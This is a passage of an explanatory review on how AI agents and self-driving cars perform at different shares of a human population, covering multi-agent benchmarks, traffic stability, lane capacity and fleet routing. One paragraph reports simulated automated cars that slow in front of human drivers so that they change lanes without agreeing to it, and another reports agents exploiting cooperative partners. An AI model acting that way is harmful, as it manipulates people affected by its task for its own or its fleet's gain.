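| Agreeing on one of three colors | 12.6 | 11.4 | 1.3 to 6.0 | 12.6 |
| Dividing up territory | 236.3 | 186.4 | 27.3 | 230.2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 7.1 | 7.4 to 10.7 | 30.9 to 52.3 | 7.1 |

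In the color game, a single visitor barely disturbs seven residents but loses at least half its own reward. Some colors are worth less than others, so a visitor can't always match its old reward. But agents trained specifically for the visitor tests earned 6.4 to 8.7, which means much of the loss was avoidable.

The prisoner's dilemma reverses the pattern because the visitor exploits hosts who start out cooperative. Only the tested agents' rewards count towards the score, so a visitor can score highly either by fitting in or by exploiting the hosts. A tester has to look at the hosts' rewards to tell which, and Leibo and colleagues propose these as a secondary measure.

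Agents that learn only to cooperate have the opposite weakness. In a stag hunt, self-interested A3C agents earned 29.8 in training and 28.6 when they visited a population of hare hunters. Agents trained to maximize the whole group's reward earned 26.0 in training and only 6.6 as visitors, since they had never had to deal with anyone who wouldn't cooperate.

Agents trained together can also do badly under universalization, where copies of one agent fill every seat. In a game about running chemical reactions, a group trained with another algorithm, OPRE, scored 237.9 in training and 139 to 178 with unfamiliar partners, but only 1.5 under universalization. The group had divided the work among its members, and copies of one specialist couldn't do all the jobs.

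*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a berry-growing game in which four visitors who prefer red berries join twelve residents who plant green ones. Each color ripens faster the more of it there is, and by the game's formula a field of one color initially ripens three times as fast as an even mix of three colors. The visitors therefore do best to follow the local convention and plant green, even though this means giving up the color they prefer. In one of the paper's cooking tests, an agent that moved at random outscored every trained agent, because it stayed out of the way of competent cooks while the trained agents interfered.

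Agents built on language models are first trained on human writing, which should help them follow human conventions. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that placed such agents in visitor and resident roles in negotiations, strikes and outings to the pub. The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Having to follow conventions lowered an agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points, as did having to persuade or negotiate. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small and now well outdated model, so the results provide little evidence about what current models can do.

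### A varying number of teammates

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building one agent that can work with unfamiliar teammates. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) extends it to teams in which one developer controls N of the M members, and N varies from one task to the next. The controlled share is N/M.

They illustrate the difference with a game for three players. Each picks 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one player picks 1. The players that the developer doesn't control pick 1 a third of the time. A developer who controls only one player wins 4/9 of the games whatever that player does. Two players who both always pick 1 never win, but testing one player can't reveal that this policy is bad.

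If two controlled players follow the same policy and choose independently, they do best by picking 1 a third of the time, like everyone else, and the team still wins 4/9 of the time. If one always picks 0 and the other always picks 1, the team wins 2/3 of the time. If all three players are controlled, the team can win every time. A lone agent can do no better than mimic the others, but as the controlled share grows, mimicry still wins only 4/9 of the time while a coordinated plan wins more often. The plan requires the agents to take different roles, which copies can do only if something distinguishes them.

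In larger games, Wang and colleagues trained agents to infer how their teammates behave and adjust to them. These agents usually outperformed the alternatives and coped better with new teammates.

### People who adapt

In most of these tests, the other drivers, players or teammates don't adapt to the AI. The recorded drivers follow their original paths whatever the AI car does, and some hit it from behind. The stand-ins in Overcooked repeat habits learned from earlier players, and in *Shapley Machine* (2025), a follow-up on N-agent teamwork, the uncontrolled teammates also keep fixed policies. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* used live participants for its kitchen tests because people adapt to their partners, but few studies have followed people long enough to see a convention change.

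This can bias the results in either direction. In the delivery example at p = 0.5, a test with recorded humans would show AI agents doing worse after switching to files, so the developer would reject the switch, even though real people might follow and leave everyone better off. At the narrow bridge, recorded drivers who always give way would make a car that pushes ahead look successful, while real drivers might learn to stop giving way. Testing at a fixed AI share also misses the transition. The Diplomacy experiments cover AI shares of one seat in seven and six in seven, but not the shares in between, where people would be deciding whether to change.

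## Self-driving cars in human traffic: gaps, capacity and stop-and-go waves

A self-driving car has to work well with the cars directly in front of and behind it. When the AI share p is low, people nearly always drive both of those cars, and as p rises, both are increasingly often automated. Unlike the Diplomacy experiments, studies by traffic engineers have covered several shares between 0 and 1, and some have used real cars and real drivers.

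### Braking that the driver behind expects

If two cars are travelling at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind stops in time only if its driver's reaction time is shorter than the gap in seconds between them. *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (Sekar and Nezamoddini, 2025) puts human reaction times at 0.7 to 2.0 seconds. With a gap of 1.5 seconds, the quickest drivers would have 0.8 seconds to spare and the slowest would hit the car in front. Drivers usually avoid a collision at such gaps because they look past the car ahead, see a queue or a red light, and expect that car to brake. They don't get this warning when an automated car brakes for something they can't see or wouldn't have braked for.

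This is the main reason for an automated car to drive as people do when such cars are rare. If the two kinds of car are randomly mixed, a fraction 1 − p of the cars behind it have human drivers. The automated cars react in about 0.1 seconds in Sekar and Nezamoddini's simulation, so a sudden stop ahead is much less of a problem for them. Human-like braking therefore becomes less valuable as p rises, though it keeps some value as long as people are driving. In simulations by Cornelisse and colleagues, a little human data made cars safer among recorded human drivers, which supports the argument for driving as people do when p is low.

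Being predictable is slightly different from mimicking human drivers, however, since a car that never brakes sharply is easier to follow than a typical human driver. *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reviews several small road tests of this. In one, by Rahmati and colleagues, people were more comfortable following an automated car than a human-driven one. In another, by Zhao and colleagues, how people followed an automated car depended more on whether they trusted such cars than on how the car drove. But if a car drives smoothly by always giving way, other drivers may learn to push in.

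### How much road the cars take up

The number of cars a lane can carry depends on the average gap between them. Let H be the time between one car's front bumper and the next car's when the second car keeps a normal distance, and h the shorter time when it follows closely. *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani, 2018) derives the capacity of a lane under two assumptions about which cars can follow which others closely.

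In the first case, an automated car can follow any car closely. A fraction p of the cars keep the short gap h and the rest keep the long gap H, so the average gap is ph + (1 − p)H, which falls in a straight line as p rises. In the second case, an automated car can follow closely only if the car in front is also automated. If the order of the cars is random, the chance that a car and the one ahead of it are both automated is p², so the average gap is p²h + (1 − p²)H. Capacity in cars per hour is 3,600 divided by the average gap in seconds. The table uses 0.9 seconds for h and 1.8 seconds for H.

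| p | Close behind any car | Close behind automated cars only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.2 | 2,220 | 2,040 |
| 0.5 | 2,670 | 2,290 |
| 0.8 | 3,330 | 2,940 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

Under the second assumption, the last fifth of the cars to become automated add more capacity than the first four-fifths. The calculation uses the square of the automated share, as it did for the secret handshake, which explains why the review of cruise control reported a large gain only when every car had the radio equipment.

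Which assumption holds depends on the technology. A car that relies on radar or cameras has to detect the car ahead slowing down before it reacts, while two cars in radio contact can brake together, so the shortest gaps probably require radio. In a simulation of radio-equipped cars by Liu and colleagues, summarized by Zheng and colleagues, capacity rose roughly with the square of the share of such cars. If automated cars keep longer gaps than human drivers do, the first formula still applies, but capacity falls as p rises, as it did for the three-second cars in the motorway example at the start.

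The square comes from the random order of the cars, so sorting them changes it. Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018), in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, showed that the linear formula applies again if all the automated cars in a lane drive in one long group, even if they can follow only each other closely. They also showed that when the order within each lane is random, spreading the automated cars evenly over the lanes gives the lowest capacity. If two-thirds of the cars on a two-lane road are automated, the road carries about 5,140 cars an hour when they are evenly mixed and 6,000, or 17% more, when one lane is all automated and the other all human. With these gaps, sorting can't increase capacity by much more than 17% at any share of automated cars.

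A city might therefore want to reserve a lane for automated cars, but doing so too early reduces the road's capacity. At p = 0.2, the single lane left to humans on a two-lane road carries 2,000 cars an hour. Because humans drive 80% of the cars, the whole road carries only 2,500, compared with 4,080 when all cars share both lanes. By the same arithmetic, reserving a lane increases capacity only above about p = 0.59 on a two-lane road and p = 0.28 on a four-lane one. A simulation by Van Arem and colleagues, also in Zheng and colleagues' review, found that a dedicated lane made traffic worse when fewer than 40% of cars were automated.

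Automated cars could also group themselves together. Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues simulated automated cars that do this by exploiting human impatience. The automated car slows down in front of a person, who changes lanes and leaves a space for it to join the others. This may well increase capacity, but the blocked driver has not agreed to it, and most people would call the same behavior rude in a human driver.

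Tight groups of cars can block lane changes, which the formulas don't account for. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, once more than 60% of cars had the equipment, capacity near an exit dropped significantly as a larger share of drivers wanted to exit, because they couldn't find gaps to change lanes. Close followers would need some rule for opening gaps when they are the majority, but not when they are a minority.

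### How a wave grows

Capacity is how much traffic a lane can carry when all the cars move at a steady speed, which they often don't when traffic is dense. One driver brakes slightly, each driver behind brakes a little harder, and farther back the cars stop even though nothing is blocking the road.

A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance shrinks as it passes from each car to the one behind, and string unstable if it grows. Many cruise-control systems behave roughly as if they chose their acceleration by the rule

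k₁(s − τv − η) + k₂(u − v).

Here s is the distance to the car ahead, v is the car's own speed and u is the speed of the car ahead. The car tries to keep a distance of τ seconds of travel plus a fixed η meters. The number k₁ sets how strongly it corrects a wrong distance, and k₂ how strongly it matches the speed of the car ahead. Shang and Wang (2026), in *A Unified Dynamical Modeling Framework for Cruise Control and Adaptive Cruise Control*, give the condition for string stability as

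k₂τ + ½k₁τ² ≥ 1.

With values fitted to a commercial system (k₁ = 0.053, k₂ = 0.293 and τ = 0.937), the left side of the stability condition is only 0.30, so the line of cars is far from stable. Stabilizing it by changing τ alone would require raising τ to about 2.7 seconds. With five-meter cars at 83 km/h, that would cut the flow from about 2,200 cars an hour to about 1,050. Alternatively, each car could respond three and a half times as strongly to differences between its speed and that of the car ahead, but delays in the sensors and brakes may not allow this. A designer who can't speed up the car's responses therefore has to choose between smooth traffic and high flow.

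A single car that damps waves can nevertheless offset many human drivers who amplify them. Suppose each human driver makes a dip in speed 5% bigger. After 24 drivers, the dip is 3.2 times its original size. If the next car passes on only 30% of it, the dip ends up slightly smaller than it was at the start. In this made-up case, one damping car in 25 is enough to stop waves from growing.

To damp a stop-and-go wave, a car has to drive at the average speed of the traffic instead of matching every change in speed of the car in front. The gap between them then widens when the car in front speeds up and narrows when it slows down. The car and the drivers behind it cover the same distance in the same time, with much less braking.

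### One car in twenty-one

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested this with 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane circular track 260 meters around. They told the drivers to behave as if in rush-hour traffic and to catch up whenever a gap opened. Waves appeared in every run, with no obstacle to cause them. After at least 45 seconds of this, one car began to hold a steady speed. The table compares the traffic just after the wave appeared with the best period of control.

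| How the one car was controlled | Fuel, liters per 100 km | Hard braking, events per car per km | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, with a speed set from outside | 24.6 → 14.1 | 8.58 → 0.12 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| A trained human driver | 21.8 → 17.0 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| Software that estimated the speed itself | 29.0 → 20.9 | 9.66 → 2.47 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

In all three runs, fuel use and braking fell substantially across the whole fleet, not only in the controlled car. The gain in flow is less certain. Flow rose by 14.1% in the first run but fell by 2.5% in the third. The first run's highest flow, 2,133 cars an hour, also came after the driver had taken over from the software and the wave was returning, so something besides the control, perhaps practice, was making the traffic faster.

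The set speed also had to be right. At 6.5 meters a second, flow was slightly lower than with the wave. At 7.5 the traffic ran smoothly, but at 8.0 the controlled car kept catching up with the car in front and the wave came back. In the first two runs, an observer who could see the whole track chose the speed, but a car on a motorway has no such observer.

These runs are an exception to the proposal that a minority should mimic the majority. At p = 0.05, the one car helped most by driving differently from the others. It needed no cooperation from them, and it confused nobody, because a car at a steady speed is easy to follow. The benefit doesn't depend on automation, since in the second run a person with a speedometer and clear instructions achieved a good part of it. Few people drive this way, though, and software can be relied on to keep doing it.

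On a motorway, other drivers can cut into the gap that a controlled car leaves open, which was impossible on the single-lane ring. Each driver who does so takes up part of the space that was absorbing the wave. In November 2022 researchers tested the idea with 100 automated cars on Interstate 24 in Nashville. Piccoli (2023), in *Control of multi-agent systems*, calls it the largest experiment of its kind on an open highway up to then, and takes it as evidence that such interventions are feasible at scale. That is a more modest claim than the one made from the ring-road experiment, and the test was harder. If a road carries 7,200 cars an hour in one direction, 100 cars passing within the hour are only 1.4% of the traffic, less than a third of the share on the ring. Researchers also cannot rerun the same rush hour without the controlled cars to see what they changed.

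### The cruise control people already have

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is far more common in cars than software written to damp waves. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 car models. They drove each car behind a leader that changed speed, fitted a model like the one above to the data, and checked whether the fitted model was stable. All seven fitted models were unstable, at both the shortest and the longest following distance the driver could select.

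Seven identical cars then followed in a line behind a leader that slowed from 50 to 44 miles an hour. Each car braked harder than the one in front. The last fell below 25 miles an hour, where its cruise control switched off and the driver had to take over. Over the seven cars, the drop in speed grew from 6 to 25 miles an hour, or about 23% per car.

In simulations of the same car, the dip grew more slowly at the longest following distance than at the shortest. But longer distances let fewer cars through. For this model, the fitted values imply a flow of about 2,570 cars an hour at the shortest setting and 1,420 at the longest, for five-meter cars at 50 miles an hour. Shang and Wang note that commercial systems tend to keep longer gaps than human drivers, and they expect the harm to flow and stability to grow as more cars use these systems.

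The early stages may give little warning. If 20% of cars use cruise control, in random order, the chance that any given seven in a row all use it is about 1 in 78,000. At 80%, it is about 1 in 5. An owner who tries the system in today's traffic finds it comfortable. The test a carmaker would naturally run first, with one car following one leader, shows a small overshoot that hardly seems worth fixing.

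How bad this is depends on what the cars replace. Human drivers amplify waves too, and Gunter and colleagues caution that cruise control might still be better. The small tests reviewed by Zheng and colleagues had mixed results on fuel use. In one, automated cars always used less fuel than human drivers under the same conditions, while in another, cruise-control cars used 2.7% to 20.5% more. The review also covers a study in which Ciuffo and colleagues tested ten cruise-control cars in a line and found that instability depends on how the manufacturer programs the system and isn't inherent to it.

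Zheng and colleagues varied the share of automated cars in a trial on a straight track. They put six automated cars in lines of different lengths, so that automated cars made up 100%, 67%, 50% or 32% of the cars following a leader, which drove at a constant 20 or 30 km/h. They also ran the three longer lines with only human drivers for comparison. At 67%, the average speed of the line varied less than a third as much as with human drivers. At 50% and 32%, the automated cars had no significant effect on the growth of waves.

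These cars made the line longer at every share. At 20 km/h, it was 15% longer than the all-human line at a share of 32%, 25% longer at 50% and 30% longer at 67%. Flow generally fell as the share rose. In the lower half of the range, these cars took up more road and brought little benefit.

Six cars out of 19 did less to calm traffic than one out of 21 did on the ring, probably mostly because the two kinds of car followed different rules. The ring-road car held the average speed and largely ignored the car ahead. Zheng and colleagues' cars were each set to stay 1.5 seconds behind the car in front, so they passed on most of its changes in speed. Under Shang and Wang's condition, the settings Zheng and colleagues used give 0.79, which is closer to stability than the commercial system but still short of the 1 needed. A low AI share can be enough to calm traffic, but only if the cars are programmed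 to do so.

### A change to when the car starts following

A car with adaptive cruise control holds the driver's set speed on an empty road and starts following when it comes near another car. As a remedy, Shang and Wang suggest letting the car get closer before it switches to following, without changing the rule for how it follows. They assume that a typical commercial system switches at about 100 meters, or 4.25 seconds of travel at 83 km/h. Their model blends the two modes near the switching distance, so a shorter switching distance gives more weight to the set speed and less to each movement of the car ahead. The ring-road car relied on much the same principle.

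They simulated ten cars in a line, with the leader repeating a recorded pattern of speeding up and slowing down. The longest switching point at which the line was stable was 1.72 seconds. Lowering the switching point from 4.25 seconds to that value raised the flow by 16.4%, from 2,240 to 2,608 cars an hour, and cut the variation in speed by 34.7%. At 0.5 seconds, the shortest value they considered safe, the flow was 3,552 cars an hour, 58.6% higher than at 4.25 seconds, and the variation in speed was 39.7% lower.

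The larger gain calls for caution. A flow of 3,552 cars an hour at that speed leaves about 18 meters between bumpers. The safety rule behind it assumes that the car reacts within half a second and can brake as hard as the one in front. When Shang and Wang tried the extreme case, in which the cars only held their set speed, the second car ran into the leader after 41 seconds. All nine followers ran the same program, so the simulation covers only p = 1 and doesn't include human drivers, who might cut into the gaps or be alarmed by an automated car 18 meters behind them. The 1.72-second version loses most of the extra flow but keeps nearly all the smoothing, so it is more plausible for a road that people still drive on.

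### Is there something special about the middle?

A few studies report that traffic is best or worst at some intermediate share of self-driving cars. If traffic really behaved this way, a city might want to stop at the good share or move quickly past the bad one.

Yan and Wu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections*, trained automated cars to manage two simulated junctions without traffic lights. The training rewarded the cars for every vehicle that got through and penalized them for every collision. They learned to act as traffic lights, with one car stopping and holding the queue behind it while the other road cleared. Yan and Wu tested traffic with automated cars making up 10%, 15%, 33.3%, 50% and 100% of vehicles, and the most traffic got through at 33.3%.

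Results are worse at low shares because there are too few automated cars. With 10% automation there may be only three near the junctions, and often none where one is needed. The decline at high shares is more surprising. At p = 1, two-thirds of the automated cars could drive like the simulated humans while the rest drove as the automated cars do at 33.3%, which would match the result at that share. If one designer controls all the automated cars and they can mimic people, the best achievable result can't get worse as the share rises. A measured decline therefore means that the training failed to find the best result or that the cars couldn't mimic people.

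Yan and Wu favor the first explanation, since about 30 automated cars have to learn to coordinate at p = 1. The peak also doesn't always fall at the same share of automated cars. In their four-way junction, which has more lanes to manage, 50% automation did clearly better than 33%. The second explanation may have played a part too, because they limited the automated cars to an acceleration of 1.5 meters per second squared, while the human-driven cars could reach 2.6. A fully automated queue would therefore have cleared the junction more slowly, however well the cars were trained. Other work suggests that the true ceiling at p = 1 is high. *Teaching Cars to Drive* (Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos, 2025) reports research showing that fully automated junctions without lights could double the capacity of junctions with lights and human drivers.

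Sekar and Nezamoddini's simulation produced both bad and good results at intermediate shares of self-driving cars. Their program learned to control the lights and lane use at a large four-way junction, and its score combined delay, safety and fairness between self-driving and human-driven cars. They ran it 20 times at each share. Scores closer to zero are better, and the spread is the standard deviation across runs.

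| p | Score | Spread of score | Total delay, seconds | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −344 | 287 | 3,381 | 5,540 |
| 0.2 | −384 | 414 | 2,931 | 5,025 |
| 0.4 | −472 | 366 | 3,207 | 4,817 |
| 0.6 | −342 | 202 | 3,088 | 4,931 |
| 0.8 | −425 | 321 | 3,172 | 4,990 |
| 1 | −414 | 374 | 3,307 | 5,417 |

Sekar and Nezamoddini interpret the low score at 40% as a phase of instability, with enough automated cars to disrupt traffic but too few to coordinate, and the high score at 60% as the point where coordination starts to work. The results are too noisy to support this interpretation. The gap between the worst and best scores is 130 points, and with 20 runs each, the standard error of that gap is about 93. Chance alone could easily produce such a gap, particularly between the two most extreme of six results. The score at 60% is also almost the same as with no automated cars. Delay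 was lowest at 20%, and safety violations were fewest at 40%, so the best share depends on the measure used. Elsewhere in the same paper, delay falls by 65.9% between p = 0 and p = 1, whereas in this table it falls by 2%.

Neither study, then, gives a city a reason to aim for or avoid a particular share of automated cars. But the argument that more automation can't make traffic worse holds only if one designer retrains the cars, for the good of all traffic, each time the share changes. Cars on sale keep the program they came with, and each carmaker writes its own, so an intermediate share can be the best or the worst. Zheng and colleagues report that VanderWerf and colleagues simulated ordinary adaptive cruise control two decades ago and found a small gain in motorway capacity, which shrank as more cars used the system and became a loss above 60%.

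## Choosing routes as a fleet or as many identical agents

The self-driving cars in the motorway studies mostly controlled their speed and the gaps they left. AI agents can also choose which road to take, and that choice is a congestion game. The result at a given AI share p depends heavily on how the agents' choices are connected. One operator may steer all the agents and spread them over several roads. Or the agents may serve thousands of separate people and still pick the same road on the same morning, because they run the same model and read the same traffic report.

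### A fleet that works for everyone

Suppose two roads lead into a town. The slow road always takes an hour. The fast road takes 2x hours, where x is the fraction of all cars that use it. If every driver takes whichever road is quicker, half the cars end up on each and everyone's journey lasts an hour. The average journey would be shortest if only a quarter of the cars took the fast road. Those cars would arrive in half an hour, and the average for all cars would be 52.5 minutes.

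A city might try to move closer to this by asking an AI fleet to use the slow road while human drivers still choose for themselves. Game theorists call this Stackelberg routing, after an economist who studied markets where one firm moves first and the others respond. The table shows the result when the fleet is a share p of the cars and its operator minimizes the average for everyone, including people outside the fleet.

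| p | Cars on the fast road | Fleet passengers, hours | Human drivers, hours | Average, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 25% | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

A fleet that makes up less than half the traffic achieves nothing, because human drivers take the places it leaves on the fast road, as they did on the back street in the earlier example. Above half, there are too few human drivers to fill all those places. At 75% the fleet reaches the best possible average, and a larger fleet has to send some of its own cars down the fast road to maintain that average.

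Up to that point, human drivers get the whole benefit. The fleet's passengers still take an hour, but at p = 0.75 any one of them could save almost half an hour by driving. If people are free to leave the fleet, they presumably will, and the benefit disappears once the fleet has shrunk to half the traffic. The operator can't keep passengers by letting them take turns on the fast road, because up to p = 0.75 it sends no cars there. It would have to offer cheaper rides, or the city would have to charge human drivers for the fast road.

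A company that cared only about its own passengers would keep fewer of its cars off the fast road. With 75% of all cars, it would do best to send a sixth of its fleet down that road. Its passengers would then average 57.5 minutes and human drivers would take 45. The overall average would be 54.4 minutes, compared with 52.5 under a public-spirited fleet. In this example, the self-interested company would achieve three-quarters of the saving that a public-spirited fleet could, and its customers would have less reason to go elsewhere.

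### The smallest fleet that helps

The threshold of one half is specific to these roads. *Stackelberg thresholds in network routing games or the value of altruism* (Sharma and Williamson, 2009) gives the general rule for parallel roads whose travel times rise linearly with traffic. Some roads carry fewer cars when everyone is selfish than they would in the best arrangement. The threshold is the smallest amount of traffic that any of these roads carries when everyone is selfish. In the example, the slow road is the only such road, and selfish drivers put half the cars on it. If a fleet of that size or smaller takes the slow road, it only replaces drivers who would have taken it anyway.

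The threshold can therefore be much lower. If the fast road takes 1.25x hours, selfish drivers put 80% of the cars on it, and any fleet with more than 20% of the traffic can help. A fleet with 30% cuts the average trip from 1 hour to 0.91. If the fast road takes x hours, selfish drivers leave the slow road empty, and even the first fleet car to use the slow road helps. If the fast road takes 4x hours, the threshold is 75%. A small fleet is most useful where selfish drivers leave one road nearly empty.

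### Gains that come in steps

A more detailed model of lane changes has the same structure. Wang, He and Li (2026), in *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, studied a stretch of highway where an on-ramp and an off-ramp lie close together. Cars passing through in the outer lane can stay there, among the cars joining and leaving, or move to the inner lane. Moving over causes trouble for others, so drivers who consider only their own delay do it too often. Wang and colleagues fitted the model to 415 results from a traffic simulator, then let a planner steer the AI cars to minimize everyone's delay. The AI share here covers only the through traffic in the outer lane.

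In their numerical example, total delay doesn't change until p reaches about 0.6. It then falls quickly, reaches its minimum near 0.7 and stays there. The lower threshold is the share of cars that would stay in the lane if all drivers were human, and the upper threshold is the share that ought to stay. On the two roads into town, the corresponding figures are 0.5 and 0.75.

The fleet's passengers fare worse here, however, because the outer lane gets slower as more cars stay in it, whereas the slow road into town takes an hour no matter how many cars use it. Between the two thresholds, the AI cars' delay rises while the total delay falls. Their delay begins to fall only above 0.7, when the planner can let some of them change lanes.

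Wang and colleagues also tried a mixture of cars that give different weights to their own delay and to everyone's. Total delay falls in several steps, separated by plateaus, as the share of AI cars grows. On each plateau, one type of car does equally well in either lane, and enough of them switch lanes to cancel the effect of adding more AI cars. In one comparison, mixing the types postponed the first improvement from about p = 0.65 to 0.75. AI cars that gave some weight to their own delay never brought total delay down to its minimum.

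The exact thresholds are only illustrative, since the model describes moving traffic and not queues. But a city that ran a trial with 10% or 30% AI cars and saw no benefit from considerate lane choice could easily conclude that it doesn't help, even if a slightly higher share of AI cars would bring a large benefit.

### Guarantees for whole networks

Real road networks have too many routes for a table like the one above, so researchers look for limits on how much selfish choices can lengthen travel. The price of anarchy is the total travel time when people choose selfishly, divided by the lowest possible total. For the two roads into town, it is 1/0.875, or about 1.14. If travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, it can't exceed 4/3 on any network. It reaches 4/3 when one road always takes 1 hour and the other takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers using it.

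A fleet can lower the ratio, but finding its best plan is computationally hard, even for parallel roads with straight-line travel times. A simpler method is to work out the ideal traffic on every road and have the fleet supply a share p of each. Kolarich and Mehr (2022), in *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks*, quote the guarantee for this method when all vehicles take up the same amount of road. The price of anarchy is then at most

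(1 + √(1 − p))² / (2(1 + √(1 − p)) − 1).

| p | Highest possible price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 1.21 |
| 0.75 | 1.13 |
| 0.9 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 1 |

A fleet with half the traffic therefore removes at least 38% of the worst-case excess. The bound can decline steadily despite the flat stretch on the two roads because it is only an upper limit. At p = 0.5, those roads are still at 1.14, below the bound of 1.21.

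Copying the ideal pattern on a small scale also wastes part of the fleet. On the two roads, it puts a quarter of the fleet on the fast road, which human drivers would take anyway, and it has no effect until p = 2/3. The fleet does better by filling the slow road first and leaving the fast one to people. At p = 0.75, this brings the average trip to 0.875 hours instead of 0.945.

Having a single planner make the choices also matters. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, note that altruistic drivers can worsen congestion in some networks, but show that altruism helps in series-parallel networks, which are built by joining roads end to end or side by side. A planner that controls a whole fleet of ordinary cars can avoid the harm on any network, since it can always send them where selfish drivers would have gone. An altruistic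 car that decides alone can't count on the others to fit in with its choice.

The guarantees also assume that travel times rise in a straight line with traffic. Swamy, in *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games*, points out that the price of anarchy has no upper limit for other curves, even with two roads. Suppose the fast road takes x¹⁰ hours, so that it flows freely until it is almost full. Selfish drivers all use it and take an hour. If 21% of them took the slow road instead, the rest would arrive in less than six minutes and the average would fall to 17 minutes. Selfish routing adds much more delay on roads that clog suddenly, and a fairly small fleet can reduce that delay much more.

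### When the AI cars are selfish too

Most AI cars will probably try to get their own passengers to their destinations quickly, as human drivers do. If AI cars and human-driven cars took up the same amount of road, the price of anarchy would be the same as in ordinary traffic. But AI cars that can follow one another closely take up less road, which could make the price of anarchy much higher.

Lazar and colleagues show this with an extreme example. Suppose 90% of cars are automated and drive so close together that they add nothing to congestion. The slow road always takes an hour. The fast road takes an hour if all the human-driven cars are on it and no time if none are. When everybody is selfish, everybody takes the fast road, which then takes an hour. If the human drivers took the slow road instead, their trip would still take an hour, but the automated cars would arrive at once. Total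 travel time would fall to a tenth, so the price of anarchy is 10. In this family of examples it equals 1/(1 − p), where p is the automated share of cars, so it is 2 when half the cars are automated and 100 when 99% are.

The problem doesn't depend entirely on the unrealistic assumption that an AI car takes up no road. For roads where travel time rises linearly with traffic, Kolarich and Mehr quote a bound of 4μ/(4μ − 1), where μ is the lowest ratio on any road of the delay an AI car adds to the delay a human-driven car adds. If both add the same delay, the bound is the familiar 4/3. It is 2 if an AI car adds half as much and 4 if it adds a third as much, and it grows without limit as μ falls towards a quarter. The bound is the same at every AI share. Ma and Mehr (2023) write in *Learning to Influence Vehicles' Routing in Mixed-Autonomy Networks* that closer following can even increase total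 delay when everyone routes selfishly.

In Lazar and colleagues' example, human drivers would lose nothing by keeping to the slow road. But each would see a nearly instant road alongside and want to use it, so the city would have to ban them from it or charge them to use it. The public-spirited fleet left the fast road to human drivers, but here efficiency requires giving it to the machines. When efficient routing keeps one group on a slower road, somebody has to decide whether that group is owed anything in return.

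### What route guidance taught

Traffic researchers faced a version of these problems when navigation systems with live traffic data first looked feasible. Drivers with these systems would have better information than everyone else, and researchers wanted to know what would happen as more drivers had it. *System performance and user response under real-time information* simulated a commuting corridor and varied the fraction of drivers with navigation and how readily they changed route.

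Later work tried to explain how many drivers use guidance. *Modeling user adoption of advanced traveler information systems* measured the value of guidance by how much time equipped drivers save compared with others. That value falls as more drivers buy guidance, until no one else would gain by buying it. *Multiple equilibrium behaviors and advanced traveler information systems with endogenous market penetration* (1998) also let uptake depend on conditions in the model. Suppose drivers without guidance keep to the slow road into town out of habit. Guidance to the fast road then saves 1 − 2p hours, where p is the share of drivers who follow it. If the price of guidance equals the value of 12 minutes of a driver's time, people stop buying it at p = 0.4.

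Researchers disagreed about whether wider use of route guidance could make traffic worse. *Route choice and advanced traveler information systems* proved that giving accurate information to more drivers can't make things worse in a simple network of parallel roads, but this result depends on how congestion works. On the roads into town, where unguided drivers take the slow road out of habit, average travel time is lowest when a quarter of drivers have guidance and rises back to an hour when half do. A forecast is also hard to make accurate once many people act on it, because their reactions change the traffic it predicts.

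### Fifty copies of one commuter

AI agents make this worse if they all react to a forecast the same way. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested this with 50 agents, each a separate call to the same small language model, GPT-5.4 mini. Every morning, each agent chose between two identical roads. A road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the fraction of commuters on it, so everyone's trip took 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 if they all chose the same road.

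Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent the rules, its own choices and travel times from the previous five days, and any traffic message for that day. They also prompted it to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. They compared four conditions, with ten 60-day runs of each.

| Message | Agents choosing the road that was emptier the day before | Average time, minutes |
|---|---|---|
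| None | 96% | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times | 69% | 71 |
| A tip naming the emptier road | 54% | 64 |
| The tip and a warning | 4% | 95 |

The best figure in the middle column is 50%, and the plain tip came close. The warning added one sentence telling the agents that many drivers were "expected to see this same information and switch" to the recommended road, which might then become congested. Almost all the agents avoided that road, so it stayed nearly empty, and the next day's message recommended it again.

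With no message, travel times were just as bad because nearly every agent left whichever road had been slow, so the crowd moved back and forth between the two. With the warning, the crowd stayed on one road. When 47 agents were on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road took 95 minutes and could have taken 26 by switching alone. This was not an equilibrium, yet none of the ten populations got out of the jam, even when Ezaki and colleagues extended the runs to 100 days.

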